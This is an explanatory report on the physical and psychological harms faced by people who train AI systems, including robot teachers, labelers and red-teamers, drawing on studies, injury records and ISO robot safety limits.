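# Protecting the people who give feedback during AI training

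## Who gives feedback to AI systems and how the work can harm them

Many AI systems learn partly from people. Feedback providers are people whose demonstrations, corrections, ratings or test attacks developers use to train or test an AI system. A human teacher is a feedback provider who trains a robot, in person or by remote control, such as an engineer who moves a robot arm through a task. A labeler rates, compares or classifies content, including the output of models. For example, a contract worker might mark the better of two chatbot answers. A red-teamer tries to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can find and correct the weakness.

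One person may do several of these jobs. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with online content in 2023, and 25 of them did at least two of three jobs: content moderation (deciding which posts break a platform's rules), labeling and red-teaming. Employment also varies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists salaried staff, outside experts, overseas vendors, crowdworkers who take small paid tasks online, and volunteers. Over 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Many are new to the work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) interviewed 17 people in and around red-teaming in China, and more than half had under a year's experience.

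### The training loop

In interactive training, the system acts, a person responds, the response changes the system, and the changed system acts again in front of the same person. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) survey this cycle for robots in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. They point out that in the worst case, a teacher cannot predict what a robot has learned until after deployment and extensive testing. Their most literal example of the cycle is an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs. The wearer tries several walking gaits and gives feedback, the machine uses that feedback to pick new gaits, and the wearer feels each update in their own body.

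The speed at which feedback changes an AI system varies widely. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot system whose policy, the part that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, updates continuously while the arm moves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic updated chatbots roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave each new version to crowdworkers, who judged only helpfulness in this weekly process. Of the project's 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 came from the initial model, so its red-teamers mostly worked with a system that didn't change.

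Developers have a technical reason to show people unfinished systems. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that preference data works best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. The people who give feedback therefore work with the system before developers have fixed its faults.

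### Forms of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the example of a worker who wants a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The worker first demonstrates the whole task by guiding the arm by hand, which is called kinesthetic teaching. The alternative is teleoperation, in which the teacher controls the robot from a distance, often with a headset or motion-capture suit. Later the arm tries the task alone and brings the leg in at the wrong angle. The worker pushes it straight, which is a physical correction because it applies to only one part of the movement.

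People can also give a blunter signal by stopping the system or taking control of it. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints while an operator stood ready to take over with a foot pedal. Under a fixed rule, the operator took control only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop the object, and gave control back once the danger had passed. Each press also became a training label, and the system learned from these labels to predict and avoid the next takeover.

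A person giving an evaluative rating judges how good the behaviour was but doesn't demonstrate a better one. Chisari and colleagues had the teacher rate movement with a gamepad. Movement is labelled 1, meaning good, by default. When the teacher presses a button, the label changes to 0, and training ignores the movement that follows until the teacher switches it back. People rate a chatbot's written answers in a similar way with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

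Labelers more often choose between two outputs, which people find easier than scoring one output on an absolute scale. In the Anthropic project, each worker wrote a message, saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

Red-teaming workers used almost the same screen, but at each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. After a warning about sensitive content, the worker wrote a short plan of attack, talked to the model for about four turns, and then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. One paid task consisted of five such conversations, which at four turns each meant reading up to forty answers.

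### How a choice becomes training data

Suppose a labeler asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The labeler picks answer A, a usable letter, over answer B, a vague suggestion to seek advice.

1. The software stores three pieces of text: the conversation so far, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Bai and colleagues also asked how strong the preference was, but they used that only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.
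2. A preference model reads the conversation with each answer and gives each a score. The preference model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number instead of text.
3. A formula turns the two scores into a probability that a person would choose A. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons.
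4. Training adjusts the preference model to make the labeler's actual choice more probable, by reducing the negative logarithm of that probability. If A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.7, the model gives A a 38% chance and the penalty is 0.97. If an adjustment moves A to 0.9 and B to 0.4, the chance rises to 62% and the penalty falls to 0.47.
5. After many thousands of comparisons, developers use the scores as rewards to train the chatbot itself.

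With red-teaming data the label flips, so the answer that the worker picked as more harmful gets the lower score.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, so it need not be good or even correct. The meaning of a choice therefore depends on the choice set, the options the person was really choosing among. The stored record has no field to show that a labeler wanted to get away from the page.

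### Two routes to harm

The first kind of harm is physical injury. A partly trained robot can strike the person beside it or crush a hand against a fixture, and moving it about all day can strain the back and shoulders. Mehta and Losey warn that learning by trial and error may be unsafe while people are touching the arm, but developers do combine the two. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) describe a system they built at the chip company NVIDIA, in which the teacher handles the arm during live training on tasks such as inserting memory modules. Holding down a button pauses the policy and lets the arm follow the teacher's hand. When control switches, the software resets the arm's target to its actual position, which makes a sudden jump less likely. They state that this gives no formal guarantee about the worst-case force.

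A teleoperator who stands outside the robot's reach avoids most collisions but may spend longer at the controls. Johannsmeier and Narang cite a comparison by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which 20 people programmed an industrial robot. Using a gamepad required less force than guiding the arm by hand but took longer.

The second way the work can harm people is through its content, because a partly trained or deliberately provoked model can show them violent, sexual or hateful material. A person's exposure is how much of this material they see or produce at work, how severe it is and how long the exposure lasts. Red-teamers produce it as well as see it. Gillespie and colleagues describe their work as taking on the persona of someone such as a harasser or a trafficker, inventing a plan that person might use, and then judging the model's response. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When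 Testing AI Tests Us*, call this interactional labor and argue that playing the attacker carries risks beyond those of viewing the material.

Knowing that the other party is software and that nobody gets hurt may not fully protect red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who repeated Milgram's obedience study with a virtual character. Participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew to be unreal, and their bodies still showed signs of stress. The effect was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text. This is far from evidence of lasting injury, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

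### When the risk is highest

For robots, training looks most dangerous in its early stage, when the policy moves more or less at random. Chisari and colleagues expected that a teacher would have to intervene most of the time during the first few episodes, so they recorded ten demonstrations and trained on those before letting the arm act. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the operator's share of control fell to zero on the simpler grasping tasks. On a drawer-opening task, it ended at 1.8% of steps with their method and 11.3% with the comparison method. These figures come from a single operator and measure takeovers, which are at best a rough stand-in for danger to a person.

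In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a training system for industrial assembly, the operator can deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot learns to recover from them. Someone also has to keep watching even when little goes wrong, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, name fatigue from constant vigilance as one of the limits on human supervision.

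Red-teamers' exposure to harmful material follows a different pattern. They see it mainly when an attack succeeds, because a failed attack usually ends in a refusal. Anthropic's interface increased this exposure by continuing each conversation from the more harmful answer, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Safety training reduces the number of successful attacks. Ganguli and colleagues compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that those trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew, while plain models did not. The work doesn't necessarily get gentler at the same rate, because a model that resists crude attacks calls for more inventive ones. One red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues offered the motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better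 your work." Automation may have a similar effect, since *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that software increasingly takes over routine labeling and leaves people with the complex and sensitive material.

### Names for the psychological injuries

Secondary traumatic stress refers to trauma symptoms caused by witnessing or reading about harm done to others, such as intrusive images, nightmares and avoidance. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a formal diagnosis. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of PTSD. Content moderators have cited this in lawsuits against their employers.

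Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from Litz and colleagues. It fits red-teaming closely because red-teamers spend their days writing requests they would condemn if anyone else wrote them.

Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job and a declining sense of being good at it, caused by prolonged stress at work. It can happen without any traumatic content, as when a labeler has an impossible quota of traffic light pictures. A filter that hides gore would not help that worker.

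### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls is a standard way of ranking safeguards in occupational safety. It places measures that change the hazard itself, and tend to work whatever the worker does, above those that leave the hazard in place and depend on people behaving correctly every time.

| Level | Teaching a robot | Working with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Train with nobody near the machine | Let software write and score the attacks |
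| Substitute something milder | Practise in simulation | Use a written description in place of an image |
| Engineer a barrier | Limit contact force in the controller | Blur images, remove colour, mute sound |
| Organise the work | Set rules for takeovers and shift lengths | Give warnings, breaks and a right to skip |
| Protect the individual | Provide protective clothing | Offer counselling and resilience training |

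Liu et al. aim at the top level with a method that removes the supervisor from the robot's training loop. *SHaRe-RL* is at the third level, with a control layer that limits contact forces. Anthropic's measures for its red-teamers were organisational. They included risk disclosure (telling workers before a task what harmful content or danger it may involve) and a free choice of topics. A full opt-out goes further by letting a worker skip an item or task without penalty.

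The ranking comes from work with machines and chemicals, and it applies imperfectly to distressing content. Gillespie and colleagues fear that partly automating red-teaming would make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their care, even though removing people from the work seems like the best protection. They are also wary of taking reassurance too easily from the lowest-ranked protections, such as on-call therapists. Organisers of a red-teaming event have called it safe because nobody used the therapists, but people may not have felt able to.

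### Harm to people and harm to the feedback

Measuring the size of the harm requires counting injuries or symptoms, as well as the people exposed and the hours they worked. Averages can mislead when exposure is uneven. In Ganguli's study, for example, about 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

Danger and distress can also distort the feedback. A teacher who is afraid of a robot arm may let go of it early, and a labeler may click quickly to get a disturbing picture off the screen. The system then trains on these reactions as though they were judgments. Yin and colleagues guarded against a mild version of this by keeping their takeover predictor out of the system's estimate of long-term reward, so that one operator's habits would not directly change that estimate. Such effects are hard to detect among labelers because calm people also disagree. Bai and colleagues agreed with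 their crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers only about 63% of the time.

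## Injury records from robot work

Injury records are the most direct evidence of physical harm to people who teach robots. But officials sort them by industry, machine and kind of injury, and rarely by whether the injured person was teaching a robot. Researchers therefore have to infer much about injuries to teachers by comparing teaching with similar work.

### The main counts

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, looked for deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles this census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. It has no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to check that a robot was involved. This left 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them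 (78%), a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person. Maintenance came up in 24 descriptions (59%). Seventeen of those specified the type of maintenance, and in 12 it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

*Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in reports of severe injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

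The largest collection comes from Ohio. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state's compensation database by keyword and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers independently rated each case on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not, then settled the uncertain ones together, keeping 1,076 claims. About 85% of these were minor, meaning the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work.

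*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. In 52% of them a machine caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and collisions made up another 36%. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

| Study | Place and period | Source of cases | Cases | Information on the task |
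|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | Census of work deaths | 41 | Maintenance in 24 cases; no code for teaching |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | Severe injury reports to OSHA | 77 | No detailed study of operating conditions |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Government statistics and investigations | 369 | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |
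| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | Type of accident and occupation; no count for teaching |

### How close the numbers come to teaching

The Korean figure of 11% for installation or preparation amounts to about 41 accidents. This category probably includes engineers teaching a new robot its positions, but presumably also people mounting the machine and running its cables. Some teaching accidents probably fall under the other two categories, because engineers also adjust a robot's program during repairs and production runs. Teaching's share of accidents could therefore be higher or lower than 11%. Lee and colleagues explain that the accidents in the 46% for operation mostly happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

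One of their case studies comes closer to kinesthetic teaching. After workers reinstalled a robot that flips glass panels, an operator went inside the safety barriers and guided it by hand to check its movement. The company's risk assessment for the whole job listed 33 risks, of which 22 were mechanical and seven ergonomic. These were foreseeable harms that nobody had necessarily suffered.

The clearest official example of a teaching accident is one line in an older edition of OSHA's technical manual. The chapter *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety* describes three typical accidents, and in the first, a robot arm "functioned erratically during a programming sequence and struck the operator." OSHA doesn't give the date, place or injury. The chapter also cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, program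 touch-up, maintenance, repair, testing, setup or adjustment. It gives no numbers for these activities, so readers can't tell how many of the accidents happened during programming.

A person who teaches a robot with a pendant, a hand-held control panel, may stand within the robot's reach while the usual safeguards are off. In what OSHA calls walk-through teaching, an older name for kinesthetic teaching, the teacher holds the arm itself under the same conditions. Maintenance workers are in much the same position, which is a good reason to group them with teachers. The maintenance deaths in Layne's study are therefore relevant to teachers, but only as indirect evidence.

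For conventional robots, the comparison probably makes teaching look more dangerous than it is. The teacher has the controls and the robot should be moving slowly (OSHA recommended a limit of 250 millimetres per second), whereas some maintenance workers died because a machine started unexpectedly. Layne describes one of these workers, who was on top of a robot looking for tools when an injection moulding machine began its automatic cycle.

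With a robot that learns, the comparison could err in the other direction. A fixed program moves unexpectedly because of a fault, a mistake or a change in its surroundings, whereas a partly trained policy makes unplanned movements as an ordinary part of training. OSHA considered the greatest human error to be over-familiarity with a robot's repeated motions, which leads people to put themselves in danger. A teacher whose robot changes after each correction could instead misjudge it because earlier experience may no longer apply.

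The Ohio claims may well include teaching accidents, because "teach pendant" was one of the search terms, but Suresh and colleagues don't report how many claims matched that term. The largest occupational groups were welders and related trades (123 claims) and labourers and material movers (108). Robot programmers and trainers don't appear among the ten largest groups, and the occupation was unknown in 22% of claims.

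### Missing hours and missing injuries

Installation and preparation accounted for 11% of the accidents in the Korean figures, but Lee and colleagues don't report the hours spent on this work, so we can't tell how dangerous it was per hour. If it took up 2% of robot workers' hours, it would be about five and a half times as dangerous per hour as robot work on average. If it took up 20%, it would be only about half as dangerous as the average.

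The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. US deaths ranged from seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This might mean each robot became less deadly, but worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the time American workers spent near robots. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts.

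Records of severe accidents also miss most injuries. Layne found six robot-related deaths in Ohio in 26 years, while Suresh and colleagues found over a thousand injury claims there in 20. The claims are incomplete too, because the Ohio system leaves out the self-employed, many temporary and contract workers, and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Some injured workers also never file, because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. Lee and colleagues concentrated on sudden injuries because data on chronic ones were hard to get, so their figures would not include arm pain that developed over months of teaching a robot.

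Incomplete descriptions also make the records harder to interpret. Layne found that 42% of the deaths from 1992 to 2004 involved maintenance, compared with 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. At least part of this increase may come from fuller descriptions, because the census gave officials much more room to describe each death from 2011 onward. The share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. So a short entry that doesn't mention programming is weak evidence that nobody was programming.

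Finally, the machines are mostly older types of robot. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat a set program. OSHA's chapter covers only fixed industrial robots and expressly excludes mobile and teleoperated ones. The Ohio study classes 76% of its claims as collaborative, but this category covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, all of which a robot can do without learning anything from the person beside it.

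### Accidents and allegations around newer robots

Press reports and lawsuits describe more recent workplaces, though with much less checking. Fortune (2023) relayed an account by the news site The Information of an accident at Tesla's Texas factory in 2021. According to two unnamed witnesses, an engineer started work on three robots without realising that one was still on. It pinned him against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm with its claws, until another worker hit an emergency stop button. Tesla sent the county an injury report about a worker with a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot, so the injury is better supported than the story of how it happened. A later researcher also couldn't tell from that description whether the engineer was programming, testing or repairing.

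A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, concerns machines much more like the ones people now train. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court on November 21, 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

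Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's allegation that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. He also alleges that Figure cooperated with his effort to add an emergency stop button, then more or less abandoned it. The company says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his claims falsehoods that it will discredit in court.

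These are allegations, not findings. The most important one for injury records is that in his first week Gruendel found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents. If this is true, the company would have had no record of a near miss like the one with the refrigerator. Studies of official records wouldn't include it either, because they start with cases in which someone was injured.

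### Strain and motion sickness

Many companies now collect robot training data through teleoperation or by recording people's movements. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that data collectors for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, had experienced back and neck injuries and severe motion sickness. This is a press account, so it can show that the work may cause such harm but not how often it does.

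Tesla's recruitment makes the complaints easy to believe. Rogelberg (2024), in *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits*, described the job as a way to train the company's humanoid robots. heise's *Tesla hires over 50 people for Optimus training in motion capture suits* adds that collectors had to move around in the suit and a virtual reality headset for more than seven hours of a roughly eight-hour day. They also had to be between 1.7 and 1.8 metres tall, roughly the robot's height. Ideally, applicants would tolerate the sickness and disorientation that headsets can cause. Tesla therefore foresaw the sickness and dealt with it at least partly by looking for people who could bear it.

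Symptoms of this sickness include nausea, dizziness, sweating, headache and eye strain, and they can last for some time after the person takes the headset off. The most widely discussed explanation is that the eyes see movement that the body isn't making, which conflicts with what the balance organs in the inner ear detect. A teleoperator who stands still while watching the view from a robot's moving camera would be at obvious risk.

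Strain has a simpler cause, which is repetition. *三工视频·新360行之人形机器人训练师丨我是机器人的“班主任”* (柳, 2026), a video report from the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, profiles Tan Ning, a trainer in Qingdao who wears a headset and uses hand controllers to make a robot's gripper pick up a water bottle. She repeats a single action 1,000 times. The base of her thumb goes from sore to numb, and after several thousand recordings in a day, her fingers stay stiffly half bent without her noticing. The profile is cheerful and presents all this as a source of pride, so the newspaper had little reason to exaggerate the discomfort. However, it covers only one person and doesn't establish a lasting injury.

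Other accounts suggest that her workload is not unusual. A training centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). If all 40 work every day, that is more than 500 each, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) cites a report by the news site Rest of World about workers in headsets and exoskeletons who fold clothes, stack blocks or open and close a microwave door hundreds of times.

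The amount of usable data also understates the physical effort. Chen, a trainer quoted in the Gansu provincial government's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*, gets only about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials. An employer that estimated strain from the size of its finished dataset would miss more than half of the working day.

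The work is similar in the United States. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a Los Angeles Times report from June 2026, follows Fernando Flores, who operates robot arms for the data company Encord. He can spend eight hours a day making them pour the same cup of coffee, and he deletes the record when they spill it. "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort," he says, though he adds that it becomes second nature. Discomfort like this probably wouldn't lead to a compensation claim, and it certainly wouldn't appear in a count of severe accidents.

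柳 reports that in July 2026 China's labour ministry proposed a new official occupation for technicians who work with this kind of robot. If the category is used in injury statistics, researchers could count injuries among these technicians, but they would also need the hours worked to calculate a rate.

### Whether remote teaching removes the harm

People who control a robot from far away are not at risk of being hit by it. Tutor Intelligence keeps 100 robot arms in Watertown, Massachusetts, and the people who control them work in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Some Chinese companies collect training data without a robot. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes recruits who wear sensors while tightening screws, picking fruit or folding clothes in ordinary workplaces and homes. They face the existing hazards of those places, but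 there is no robot to hit them.

Some teleoperators, however, work close to the robot. Flores controls arms that are near him, and after each attempt he pours the coffee back into the pot by hand, so he reaches into the robot's workspace hundreds of times. Many of the workers in Layne's study died during a similar interruption, when they reached in to clear or check a machine. A die-casting robot is far more dangerous than an arm that pours coffee, and the risk to Flores is probably small as long as the arms stay idle during every reset.

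US workplace safety investigators have also found reasons to protect operators of newer machines. Working by remote control doesn't protect operators enough if they can still walk into the machine's path. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* advises employers to train operators to manage power cables, and to consider installing proximity warnings that keep workers at a safe distance and giving the operator a spotter.

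Strain injuries in robot work can also be expensive, even though the robot hits no one. In the Ohio claims, overexertion accounted for 222 cases, or 21%, and cost $10,121 on average, compared with $5,503 for contact with objects and equipment. The medians were much lower, at $885 for overexertion and $508 for contact. Most of the overexertion injuries came from lifting, pushing or repeatedly loading parts, so these figures don't measure the strain of using a headset and hand controllers.

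From this evidence, remote teaching seems to prevent collisions when the teacher is out of the robot's reach, but to cause strain and sickness in at least some workers. This is very likely a good trade for a large industrial robot, because a collision could kill the teacher. It is less clearly good for a light, slow arm, particularly if remote control makes sessions longer, as it did in Dall'Alba and Boriero's gamepad experiment. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare injuries and symptoms per hour for remote and in-person teaching of the same robot.

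Future injury records may make remote work look safer than it is. Encord's co-founder, Ulrik Hansen, plans to employ hundreds of teleoperators in California and says the work can later move to cheaper locations abroad or in the Midwest. An operator in Mexico who injures a wrist would not normally appear in an American state's compensation data. A drop in claims at a robot company could therefore mean that the work has become safer or only that it has moved elsewhere.

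## Impact tests and safety limits for robots near their teachers

Injury records seldom give the robot's speed or weight, so engineers can't use them to work out how slowly a robot must move to be safe beside its teacher. In an impact test, engineers choose the speed and weight, drive the robot into a dummy or a volunteer, and measure the result. From these measurements and a simple collision model, they can calculate a speed limit.

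### The DLR crash tests

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested one of its robot arms at the crash test centre of the German Automobile Club. The 14 kg arm had seven joints and a reach of 1.1 metres, and its designers meant it to work in contact with people. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) describe driving it into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second.

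Sensors recorded the acceleration of the dummy's head, the forces and torques in its neck, and the acceleration and compression of its chest. The test centre converted these readings into injury measures that car makers use, such as the Head Injury Criterion, which combines how sharply and for how long the head accelerates. Every measure fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band in the European car rating scheme. Even the fastest blows were slow compared with car crash tests, which usually start at about 10 metres per second. The team then let the arm hit a volunteer, at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 on the head, and observed no injury.

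Haddadin and colleagues also drove industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg into a simplified dummy head. Above a certain weight, the measure of head injury hardly rose, although they had expected heavier robots to be much more dangerous. At 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot produced an estimated 3.6% chance of a serious head injury. They compare being hit by an extremely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed.

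This is reassuring about fatal head injuries, but less so about minor ones. Car safety researchers developed the Head Injury Criterion mainly to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones, so it is a poor measure of the risk of injuries such as a broken cheekbone. In simulations with deliberately cautious assumptions, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break most bones of the face.

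The crash tests also used blunt surfaces, but working robots carry tools. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger cite forensic measurements in which a knife pierced bare skin at an average force of 76.5 newtons. That is just over half the steady force that international limits now allow on the chest.

### Why clamping is different

A person who is free to move recoils from a blow. In the dummy tests, the force on the head peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds. A person with a table or wall behind them can't recoil, and the robot keeps pressing until it stops. The robot's weight then matters a great deal, because a heavy robot is harder to stop.

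Haddadin and colleagues simulated robots striking a clamped upper jaw at 2 metres per second. The jawbone breaks at about 660 newtons. Although each robot braked as hard as it could on contact, the DLR arm produced 1,200 newtons and the 2,350 kg robot produced 23,600. At 1 metre per second, the DLR arm stayed just below the breaking point. When the robots struck a clamped chest at 2 metres per second, the DLR arm compressed it by 14 millimetres, which the researchers' injury scale rates as harmless, and the heavier robot compressed it by 228 millimetres, which the scale rates as fatal.

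Even a light, slow robot arm can be dangerous when it is almost straight, because a modest effort at the joints then produces a very large force along the arm. A person can likewise push hardest with nearly locked elbows. A rigid version of the DLR arm could break a clamped jaw if contact began within 27 centimetres of full stretch. Collision detection, which stops the arm when the joints meet unexpected resistance, reduced this danger zone to about 2 centimetres. Haddadin and colleagues judged that keeping the arm out of the zone would hardly restrict ordinary work.

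The Korean accident records fit this pattern, with more trapping and crushing than collisions.

### From pain limits to a speed limit

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, power and force limiting, keeps a robot slow, light or weak enough that contact with a person stays below set force and pressure limits.

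These limits are based mainly on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them largely to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 regions of the body. That study used slow, sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is twice as high, except on the skull and face, where it stays the same.

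Haddadin and colleagues complained in 2009 that an earlier ISO rule, which included a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, was far too strict and had no basis in injury research. Their results don't really conflict with a pain limit, because the study measured injury. For a teacher whom a robot may bump many times in a week, pain seems the better threshold.

Engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit with this formula:

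v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part just before contact, in metres per second.
- F is the highest permitted force on that body part, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre. The model treats flesh as a spring.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part in kilograms, meaning the share of the body that takes part in the collision.
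- m_R is the effective mass of the robot in kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 sets it at half the mass of the moving parts plus the load.
- μ is the reduced mass, a single figure that combines the two masses and is always smaller than either.

The formula comes from an energy balance. After contact, the flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then, the compressed flesh has stored the ½μv² of kinetic energy that the pair has lost. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for v gives the limit.

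*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a limit of 140 newtons of steady force, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. If a robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, the reduced mass of the robot and the teacher's chest is 1 / (1/40 + 1/10) = 8 kg. The maximum speed at which the robot may hit the chest is the force limit divided by the square root of the stiffness times the reduced mass. This is 280 / √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.63 metres per second, which is well below walking pace.

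The next table repeats the calculation for other robots. For the clamped chest, it uses the 140-newton limit and treats the body as immovable, so μ equals the robot's mass. The last row uses the effective mass of DLR's largest test robot.

| Effective robot mass | Limit, chest free to recoil | Limit, chest clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 0.93 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 40 kg | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
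| 100 kg | 0.33 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 1,870 kg | 0.28 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

A heavier robot always has to move more slowly. As mass increases, the speed limit levels off at 0.28 metres per second if the person can recoil, but keeps falling towards zero if the person's chest is clamped. It levels off for the same reason that the head measure did in the crash tests.

ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping, but its calculation still assumes that the body can move. Zanella and colleagues think this may understate the risk, and they recommend the stricter calculation wherever clamping is possible.

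The speed limit depends on the body part as much as on the robot. For the same 10 kg robot, it is about 0.14 metres per second for a face that is free to recoil and 0.16 for a clamped hand. A kinesthetic teacher's hands are on the robot's arm, often close to a fixture, so the chest limit could be badly misleading.

Some of the inputs are also rough. The rule of half the moving mass overstates the robot's effective mass in many positions and understates it in others. When it understates the mass, the calculated speed is too high. The tabulated forces assume a contact area of one square centimetre. A screwdriver tip has a much smaller contact area, so an engineer would have to use the pressure limit instead, which gives a lower speed.

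### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its February 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066. According to Packaging News' *What's in a name?*, the new text avoids the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot on its own. Zanella and colleagues say the change responds to the belief that some robots are safe by design, which had led to inadequate precautions.

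In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), chair of the ISO group responsible for the revision, defines an application as the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece. So an arm that passes with a padded gripper would need a new assessment if it were fitted with a blade.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the revision became a harmonised standard in the European Union on September 7, 2026, so a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

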